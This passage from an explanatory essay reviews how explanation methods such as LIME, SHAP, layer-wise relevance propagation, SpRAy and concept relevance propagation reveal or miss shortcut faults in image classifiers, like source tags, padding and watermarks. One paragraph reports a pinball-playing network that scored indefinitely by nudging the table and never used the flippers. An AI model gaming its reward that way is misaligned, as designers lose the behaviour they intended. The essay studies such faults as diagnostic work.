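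They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw up to six posts with explanations from both classifiers side by side, at most six words per explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one. The posts were chosen either by SP-LIME's selection rule or at random. Each of the four resulting groups had 100 workers. All four groups were good at choosing the better classifier, but workers did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with the selection rule than with random posts.

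No group saw the posts without explanations, so the study can't show how much the workers would have worked out from the text alone. The workers also had an easier job than an inspector. They only had to say which of two classifiers was better, while the hospital has a single classifier and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

In a further study, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each showing ten words, and marked words for deletion. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted each worker's marked words and retrained, which produced ten new classifiers. In each of the next two rounds, five workers repeated the process for every classifier, which produced 50 classifiers and then 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts. A worker needed 3.6 minutes per round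 on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of an average of 200 deleted words, 174 were chosen by at least half the workers.

This is impressive for people with no training, but every round required retraining the model. The hospital could collect the same list of bad words, or bad patches, but would then have to persuade the vendor to act on it. The study supports premise 4, that somebody can act on what explanations reveal, only where the person with the explanation can change the model or influence someone who can.

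### Huskies, wolves and snow

LIME's best-known experiment used a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They made the classifier faulty on purpose to test whether people would notice, so the experiment is not a case of LIME being used to uncover an unknown fault.

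The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

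| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since 13 more students identified the right feature after seeing them. But every student saw the explanations second, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without them. Some students might have thought of snow on a second look anyway, especially since they knew from the first question that the method of classification was of interest. Nearly half had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation, perhaps because two of the ten photographs were exceptions to the rule. An inspector looking at thousands of X-rays gets no such hint, and later user studies have tested how people do in harder conditions.

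### How local is "local"?

LIME's users must choose the kernel width, and their choice can change the explanation. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows what happens as the width approaches zero.

In that limit, according to the same paper, only the copies with a single patch covered still count, and LIME becomes a leave-one-out test. For the snow-and-tree classifier, covering either patch alone lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so each coefficient would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. Both values are correct, but they measure different effects, and a user who sees only a highlighted patch doesn't know which one LIME has computed.

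For tables of numbers, Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) derives LIME's exact coefficients for a linear model. The coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, which is reassuring, but some widths make important features disappear from the explanation. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can even change sign as the width varies, so a feature that seemed to raise the score now seems to lower it. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths.

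But *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that widening the kernel makes explanations less faithful to the model near the input, even as it makes them more stable. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found a similar problem with the spread of the altered copies. They built artificial data with eight features, in which a few features sorted the cases into six regions and different features determined the label within each region. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. It mostly picked the sorting features, and in several regions it missed the ones that mattered locally. When they shrank the spread to a tenth for one of these cases, LIME found the right features.

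An inspector who already knows the answer can adjust the settings until LIME produces it. Without that knowledge, the inspector has little basis for choosing the width, since *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that there is no widely accepted criterion for doing so on real data. The practical approach is probably to try several widths and distrust any feature that appears at only one.

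SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the main method related to LIME, replaces this choice with a rule. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) considers every method that explains an output as a baseline plus a contribution from each feature. It requires that the contributions add up to the actual output, that missing features get zero, and that a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes the feature matter more. The only contributions that meet all three conditions are the Shapley values from game theory, which average a feature's effect over every order in which one could add the features. In the snow-and-tree example, a patch adds 0 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so each gets 0.4. Adding these to the baseline of 0.1 gives the correct score of 0.9, where LIME's fit gave 0.7, but the contributions still don't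 show the interaction. Kernel SHAP computes these values with LIME's regression and a particular set of weights. SHAP has its own instability when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed its most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. This wouldn't affect the hospital while its classifier stays the same, but it might after the vendor's next update.

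### Runs that disagree

LIME covers patches at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. This instability is the most frequent criticism in a literature of more than 1,000 articles, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Fixing the random seed gives the same explanation each time, but only because it repeats the same arbitrary sample.

How much LIME's variation between runs matters depends on how people use the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people several times each, changing only the random seed. The share of the explanation given to age varied about five times as much with LIME as with Kernel SHAP. The rank correlation between two runs, which is 1 when they put the features in the same order, was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. But the top three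 features typically stayed the same, so someone looking for a feature to test would hardly notice the noise, while someone comparing the sizes of two coefficients might well be misled. The comparison favours SHAP somewhat, because Patel gave it 1,500 combinations of features with 40 background cases each, or 60,000 model evaluations, against LIME's 5,000.

Patel's more worrying result is that the surrogates often fit the model poorly. The median R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces, was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations were below 0.5. The misleading fit to the snow-and-tree classifier has a higher R², 0.67. LIME's users can compute R² for every explanation, and an inspector should ask for it.

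Researchers have proposed dozens of LIME variants. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort them by the problems they address, including instability, poor fit and slow computation. About half have no public code, so researchers often compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Knab and colleagues also find no best-practice standard for evaluating the variants. A hospital engineer would therefore have trouble finding out which version is most reliable.

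### What the patches hide

The way LIME divides an image can matter more than how many copies it makes. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. The average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43 with Quickshift, a standard way to make superpixels. It was 0.93 with boxes around each piece of text and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. But stability alone is a poor guide, because sixteen large squares are easy to rank consistently, and a square can easily contain both the cue and many irrelevant parts of the page.

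Telnoff and colleagues also tested whether how the page is divided affects whether LIME reveals a fault. Other researchers had already found that classifiers for these documents often rely on printed identification codes that happen to correlate with particular document types. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, another standard superpixel method, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, far too low for anyone to look at. The superpixels had merged the small code with the paper around it.

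This is close to the hospital's problem, since a tag in the corner of an X-ray is also small and printed. The comparison somewhat favors text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues started from the documents where text boxes had done best and did not count any where only SLIC ranked the code first. They also knew what they were looking for. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an inspector who runs LIME once with the default patches and finds nothing has learned very little.

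Covering a patch also creates an image unlike any the model saw in training. If a flat grey polygon covers part of a lung X-ray, the classifier's score may reflect the polygon more than the missing tissue. Replacing a patch can also change the image too little. LIME's image software by default fills a patch with the patch's average colour, so a patch of even white snow would hardly change. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch close to its replacement colour can get a coefficient near zero even if the model depends on it.

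Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight rules for choosing the replacement colour on a photograph of a band-aid. None made LIME rank the band-aid first, although the network's gradients suggested that it mattered. When they instead filled the gaps by inpainting, in which a second neural network paints a plausible background, LIME ranked the band-aid first. The altered copies were also much more realistic by a standard measure, but the rankings were slightly less stable and an explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4. When scraps of some rose hips remained at the edge of a gap, the second network painted the rose hips back in, so Lindl and colleagues had to widen the gaps. Their inpainting network was trained on pictures of places and celebrities, so a hospital would probably need another one for X-rays.

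Better patches and better filling cannot help LIME find a fault that depends on the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Covering one patch leaves the rest of the photograph brown, and a list of present and absent patches cannot express the colour of the whole picture. LIME would miss a scanner's contrast for the same reason. An inspector who suspected the colour could test it with one query by resubmitting the photograph in black and white, but LIME would not prompt that suspicion.

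## Relevance maps and the discovery of Clever Hans classifiers

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. An inspector with white-box access can instead trace an output back through the network's computations. The best-known way to do this is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass per image, far less computation than LIME's many queries. Researchers have used it to find some of the best-documented cases of Clever Hans behaviour.

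### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit takes the activations of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function. LRP treats the final output as a quantity of relevance. It divides this among the units one layer down, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer, which is the conservation rule:

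f(x) = Σ R (top layer) = … = Σ R (pixels).

Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. A method that gave all the relevance to the top left pixel would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which every input gets a share with the same sign as the output, so that no pixel can ever count against the answer. A unit's share therefore also has to reflect what it contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and the weight between it and unit j is wᵢⱼ, then it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

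Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A unit's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x = (1, 2), and two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₂. Its output is h₁ + 0.5h₂.

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden units are 3 and 4, and the output is 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.
2. Divide the 5 between the hidden units. h₁ contributed 3 and h₂ contributed 2, so their relevance is (3, 2).
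3. Divide each hidden unit's relevance between the inputs. Of the 3 at h₁, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 2. The 2 at h₂ all goes to x₂.
4. Add up the shares. The inputs have relevance (1, 4), which again makes 5.

The gradient for the same inputs is (1, 2). It gives the effect of a small change in each input, whereas LRP divides the network's actual output among the inputs. The difference can matter in practice. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks that had learned to play the video game Breakout by digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks. LRP assigned more relevance to the tunnel as training went on, but the gradient maps never highlighted it.

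### Why there are several rules

The basic rule gives absurd results when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives +100 from one input and −99 from another. The rule divides by their sum, which is only 1, so the two inputs get relevance 100 and −99. Researchers have devised several rules to prevent this:

| Rule | Relevance of the +100 input | Relevance of the −99 input | Total |
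|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| ε-rule, with ε = 1 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| αβ-rule, with α = 2 and β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| γ-rule, with γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |

The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a chosen amount, which keeps the scores bounded but loses some relevance. The αβ-rule divides relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately, with α + β = 1. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

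Other rules apply to the lowest layers. A black pixel has the value zero, so the basic rule would give it no relevance even if its blackness mattered. The w²-rule avoids this by using only the squared weights. The flat rule spreads relevance evenly over an area, which produces coarse maps but works where a model has no separate weight for each pixel.

People often combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that examine tissue samples, uses the ε-rule for the last layer and another rule for the layers below. The user has to choose the rule, as with the kernel width in LIME, and the choice affects what an inspector sees. With α = 1 and β = 0, for example, the map can't show any evidence against the answer.

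In the tissue study's maps, red areas support the class and blue areas count against it. Software usually divides the scores by the largest one in the image, so the strongest pixel always appears at full brightness, even when the evidence is weak. Bach and colleagues suggest scaling across a set of images to avoid this. Without that step, an inspector could easily mistake noise for a real finding.

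### The source tag on the horses

The horse classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. It measures local patterns of light and dark, summarises them for eight overlapping areas of the photograph, and gives the summaries to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. They then took a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, trained it further on PASCAL VOC photographs, and compared the two models.

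The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network scored almost the same on horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs of an object above the rest. On dogs, the Fisher vector classifier scored 42.3% and the neural network 76.2%. Someone comparing only these scores would have investigated the dog results first and had no reason to suspect a problem with horses.

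For horses, the neural network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps were strongest in the lower left corner of some photographs, where there was a small source tag. LRP produced the maps, but people noticed the corner and checked the photographs to see what was there. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection.

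Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These tests are better evidence than the maps, especially since some critics claim that relevance maps highlight watermarks regardless of what the model has learned.

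The classifier used similar shortcuts for other objects. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and boats that blocked the view of the water lowered the score for "boat". Given a shipwreck on dry land, it predicted "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues think the classifier's design encouraged this, because it summarises each area of the picture separately and can easily learn that one area predicts the label. The neural network had probably learned more robust features from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

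This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault that accuracy tests miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues go further and argue that the tag would probably still be unknown without methods like LRP. That is harder to establish, since anyone who looks in the corner can see the tag. But researchers had used the benchmark for years without reporting it, presumably because people checking the photographs focus on the horses.

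### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

Reading maps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
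4. Write the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. Put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix, D, and calculate the eigenvalues of L = D − W.
5. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are.
6. Look at the maps in each group, especially the odd ones, and work out what they have in common.

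Suppose there are six maps, three of them bright in the corner and three bright in the centre, and each map is linked to the two most like it. The links form two separate triangles, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups are rarely so tidy. If one corner map also had a link to one centre map, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one of them is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still points to two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

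For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. People who looked at the groups identified four strategies for recognising a "horse":

- a horse and rider
- a source tag on a photograph in portrait format
- a source tag on a photograph in landscape format
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions

The tag probably appears twice because SpRAy compares maps by position, and shrinking tall and wide photographs to the same square puts the tag in different places. The neural network's maps formed one large group. The photographs themselves also formed one large group, so sorting them without the maps would not have exposed the tag.

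Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so this result was a check that SpRAy could find a known fault. A fault may need to affect more than a few images for SpRAy to find it. With 1,000 pneumonia X-rays, k would be about 7, so every map would be linked to at least seven others. If only two of the X-rays had a tag, their maps could not form a separate group.

### The padding around the aeroplanes

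SpRAy's more impressive result was finding a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network's relevance maps for aeroplanes had unusually large eigengaps. When Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the maps so that similar ones were close together, they saw a small, separate group with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. They had missed this when they previously inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

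The cause was how they had prepared the images. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at its border. A wide photograph of a plane in flight therefore got plain blue bands above and below, and the network had learned to treat such bands as evidence of a plane.

To test this explanation, they replaced the repeated pixels with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or cropped the photograph to avoid padding. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score on photographs of aeroplanes, and noise lowered it most. They also tested about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, where sky-blue bands raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for bands at the top and bottom than at the sides, which makes sense if the network had learned from pictures of the sky.

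This comes closest to what premise 3 requires. Nobody suspected the padding, a normal test would have missed it because the test images had the same padding, and the algorithm picked out the group of maps that exposed it. But the people who looked at that group had prepared the images themselves, and someone else might not have known why the edges were bright. The fault may also have been minor, since the network relied mostly on the aeroplanes, and the tests measured changes in its score rather than how many photographs it misclassified.

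The hospital could not have made this discovery because it lacks the access that Lapuschkin and colleagues had. They were studying research models and had the weights, the images and the preprocessing steps. The vendor has all of these for the X-ray classifier and could run SpRAy on it now. If the vendor told the hospital how it pads X-rays, the hospital could at least submit X-rays it had already padded differently.

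### The pinball player

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network that played the Atari game Video Pinball better than humans do. Its relevance maps highlighted the ball and the high-scoring switches but not the flippers. People then watched the games and saw that the network never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. It sent the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another switch and scored there indefinitely.

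This differs from the horse tag because nudging does earn points, so the network was doing what its training rewarded. It is a fault only if the designers wanted something that would work on a real table, where such nudging would probably end the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that without the maps, people would have had to watch many more games to realise that the network ignored the flippers. That may be true, but a record of which buttons it pressed would presumably have shown this too, without access to the weights.

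### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can read the eigenvalues for 20 classes, but the standard ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues added a score, τ, to rank the classes. The score compares the distance between groups of maps with the spread within each group, and averages the result over several ways of grouping them. A high τ means the maps fall into distinct groups, so the model may be using different strategies for the same class.

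They first tested the score on faults they had planted in pictures of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they made a dataset with 20% of that digit's examples in a distinctive colour and every other example in white. They trained a network on each dataset, then coloured all the test digits to see whether the network relied on the colour. Six of the networks had a high τ. Five of these got fewer than 30% of the coloured digits right, compared with 98% to 99% of uncoloured ones, so their high scores did indicate serious faults. The sixth was less affected by the colour. The score missed a fault in the network for the digit 8, which often mistook coloured digits for 8s but had a τ close to zero.

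The method found most of the planted faults and missed at least one. Anders and colleagues also helped it by keeping the relevance scores for red, green and blue separate, because they knew that colour was the fault. People often add these scores together, which would have hidden much of the information about colour. An inspector worried about one scanner's contrast would need to make a similar choice without already knowing what the fault was.

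The ImageNet test used VGG-16, a public network, and ranked the classes by a score, τ. To check the ranking, the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random were inspected by hand for likely Clever Hans features. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of such a feature. In the other two groups the ranking was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one. A high score is therefore worth following up, but a low score does not rule out a Clever Hans feature.

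The algorithm ranked the classes and grouped the maps, and people decided which groups looked suspicious. They found:

- a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks
- the heads of mannequins wearing stoles
- a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of photographs of cartons, and another in Latin letters in the corner
- a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes
- laptop lids that someone had rendered digitally from the same angle, with different patterns on them

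The group that stands out most is not always the faulty one. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups out of 32 contained good pictures of trunks. The third consisted of bare male torsos, which often accompany swimming trunks but shouldn't be used to identify them. This class also separated best when Anders and colleagues grouped relevance scores from inside the network instead of pixel maps, probably because a torso can be anywhere in a picture, while a border is always at the edge.

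They then pasted some of the suspicious features onto every image in a test set. The cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made the network's accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck watermark barely affected accuracy, although it was bright in the relevance maps. A watermark that is bright in a relevance map is therefore not always a serious fault.

Anders and colleagues also trained a network to classify skin lesions in photographs from the ISIC 2019 collection. Some of the photographs show colourful band-aids beside the lesion, but only in the class of melanocytic nevi, which are harmless moles. A network that takes a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. Researchers already knew about the band-aids without SpRAy, and Anders and colleagues measured whether the network was sensitive to them.

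They found a direction in the network's activations that separated photographs with band-aids from photographs without them. Relevance maps suggested that this direction represented the band-aids. When they pushed every photograph's activations in this direction in the deepest layer they tried, the average probability of "melanocytic nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. These effects are large, but they come from changing activations inside the network, not from putting band-aids in photographs, so they don't show how many cancers the network would miss in a clinic.

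### Maps of single concepts

Rudin's objection applies to all of these relevance maps, because they show only where the important pixels are. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) as an attempt to answer it. CRP follows the relevance that flows through one chosen part of the network and blocks the rest.

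In the tiny network above, the relevance passing through h₁ is (1, 2) and through h₂ is (0, 2), which add up to the ordinary LRP result, (1, 4). In an image network, the chosen part is usually a channel, a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. CRP's companion method, Relevance Maximization, shows what the pattern is by finding the images in which that channel had the most relevance and displaying the parts that mattered. A person then has to name the concept, such as "fur" or "red spot".

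Older methods choose the images that activate a channel most strongly. This can be misleading, because a channel may be very active without affecting the answer. Achtibat and colleagues describe four channels that all responded to buttons. When the network identified a remote control, the channels for round buttons supported that answer and the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. These roles were roughly reversed for a laptop.

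They also used CRP to trace a watermark. An ordinary relevance map for a photograph of a safe was bright in a band across the middle, where there was faint white text. They selected that region, and the software ranked the channels that contributed most relevance there. The images that produced the strongest activation in these channels suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images for which the channels were most relevant suggested that they detected written characters. When they switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe by other features.

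The researchers then searched for other classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was important, which would have been difficult with ordinary maps. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers turned out to have similar watermarks, many of them hard to see with the naked eye, and the network was using them. Investigating one suspicious photograph had revealed a fault that affected several classes. Developers often build new models on networks trained on ImageNet, so such a fault could also spread to products unrelated to those classes. But the same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, which complicates any attempt to remove it.

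Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border. Participants saw explanations of images with the border and had to say whether it had affected the prediction. The study compared CRP with LRP, SHAP, Grad-CAM (which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients as the image changes from a blank one to the real one). Grad-CAM came second and Integrated Gradients last:

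| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would score 50% in either column. With Grad-CAM, participants wrongly blamed the border almost half the time, and with Integrated Gradients they performed at about chance level. Yet the Integrated Gradients group was the most confident in its answers, at about 77%. The CRP group was almost as confident but rated its explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to look at.

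CRP performed much better than the other methods, but participants using it still said the border affected the model's prediction in more than a quarter of the cases where it did not. Their task was also easier than an inspector's in one important respect, because they knew from the start that the possible fault was a black border.

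## Do explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected?

The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are successes, and researchers have little reason to write up a fault that their explanations failed to show. To find out how often explanations miss faults, researchers plant one in a model and check whether the explanations expose it. In these tests, explanations do fairly well when the reader knows what to look for and the fault is easy to see, but much worse otherwise.

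### Planting a fault

A planted fault is a fair test only if the model uses it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers counted an explanation map as correct if it highlighted the background, and all 15 methods did well by one of their two measures.

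Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network trained on those pictures can also do well from the animal alone. A map that highlights the dog might therefore be right. Their own test removes the ambiguity by making the original labels useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign the labels at random.
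2. Alter every photograph that now has the positive label, for instance by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network on the result.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on bird images, using five kinds of alteration (watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue). A network that uses only the bird will be right about half the time. One that is right 95% of the time must be using the alteration, so a correct map should put nearly all its relevance there. Of the 100 networks, 70 passed 95%.

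None of the five methods they tried on those networks, which included LIME and SHAP, consistently highlighted the altered area. SHAP did best. When the alteration covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its relevance there, compared with 40% for a random map. It also worked better on more visible watermarks, although inspectors need the most help with those that are hard to see.

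The methods also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If the hospital's classifier answers "no pneumonia" because an image has no tag, the map has nothing in the corner to highlight. LIME can't test the effect of adding a tag because it only covers parts of the image.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using these words. They then looked at its attention weights, which determine how much each word counts when the network combines them and which some people read as explanations. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. (One of the paper's authors is Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who co-invented LIME, so the scepticism doesn't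 come only from outsiders.)

### Maps that barely depend on the model

Some maps fail a much easier test. An explanation of a network should change if someone replaces part of the network with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the public ImageNet network, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Maps from several methods hardly changed as the upper layers became random. These methods included Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, and one preset combination of LRP rules.

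Researchers call this a sanity check. An inspector shouldn't look for faults with a method that fails it, because the network's upper layers combine what it has detected into an answer. But passing only shows that the map depends on the model in some way.

Adebayo and colleagues also flipped the labels of 10% of the training images in the bird-and-dog task. They compared the explanation map for a mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so someone looking for labelling errors would probably see nothing unusual.

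### When the inspector doesn't know what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers knew which part of the map to check. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from a more realistic case. An engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

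The experiments used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of bone development, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One class in each dataset had an added hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked the "pre-puberty" class.

To check that a model had learned the fault, they calculated a *spurious score*. They took untagged images that the model did not class as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured the fraction whose answer changed to "pre-puberty". They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

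They then scored each method on three measures, all of which use structural similarity. The known-signal measure tests whether the faulty model's map of a tagged image highlights the tag. The cause-for-concern measure tests whether the faulty model's maps of untagged images look like a normal model's, so that nothing seems wrong. The false-alarm measure tests whether a *normal* model's map of a tagged image also makes the tag look important. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

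| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern: faulty and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal and faulty models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
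| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

In the top row, where the model relies on the tag and the image contains it, all four methods highlight the tag, as they should. But the scores are not much lower in the bottom row, where the model ignores the tag. An inspector who saw a bright tag on a map would therefore have trouble telling whether the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation has the best score for a known tag but also the worst false alarms.

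The known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 with a blurred background. One would expect scores this low for a fault like a scanner's contrast, which has no obvious edge or location.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps give no warning when the reader sees only untagged images. Yet they regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the two models' maps did look different. But the engineer has only one model, so she has no normal map to compare with. Even if she had one, a difference in the maps of untagged images wouldn't make her think of a tag.

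### Testing for a concept by name

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test for a hospital tag, an inspector with white-box access would:

1. Collect images with tags and images without them, and record the network's activations for both at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights give a direction that stands for "tag".
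3. For each X-ray, calculate the gradient of the "pre-puberty" score with respect to the activations, and multiply it by that direction.
4. Count how often the result is positive. That share is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has two units, the tag direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one X-ray is (0.5, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, so moving the activations slightly in the tag direction would raise the pre-puberty score. If the dot product is positive for 90 of 100 X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept to avoid mistaking a chance result for a real one.

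When researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both and gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, TCAV gave similar results for the faulty and normal models. TCAV can therefore confirm a fault only if somebody already suspects it.

Their other method, influence functions, has the same limitation. An influence function estimates how much the model's error on one test image would change if a particular training image had more weight in training. If the test image has a tag and most of the influential training images do too, the model probably relies on tags. But the inspector has to choose a tagged image first. People sometimes judge influence rankings by how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and by that measure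 the faulty models scored better than the normal one.

### What people do with explanations

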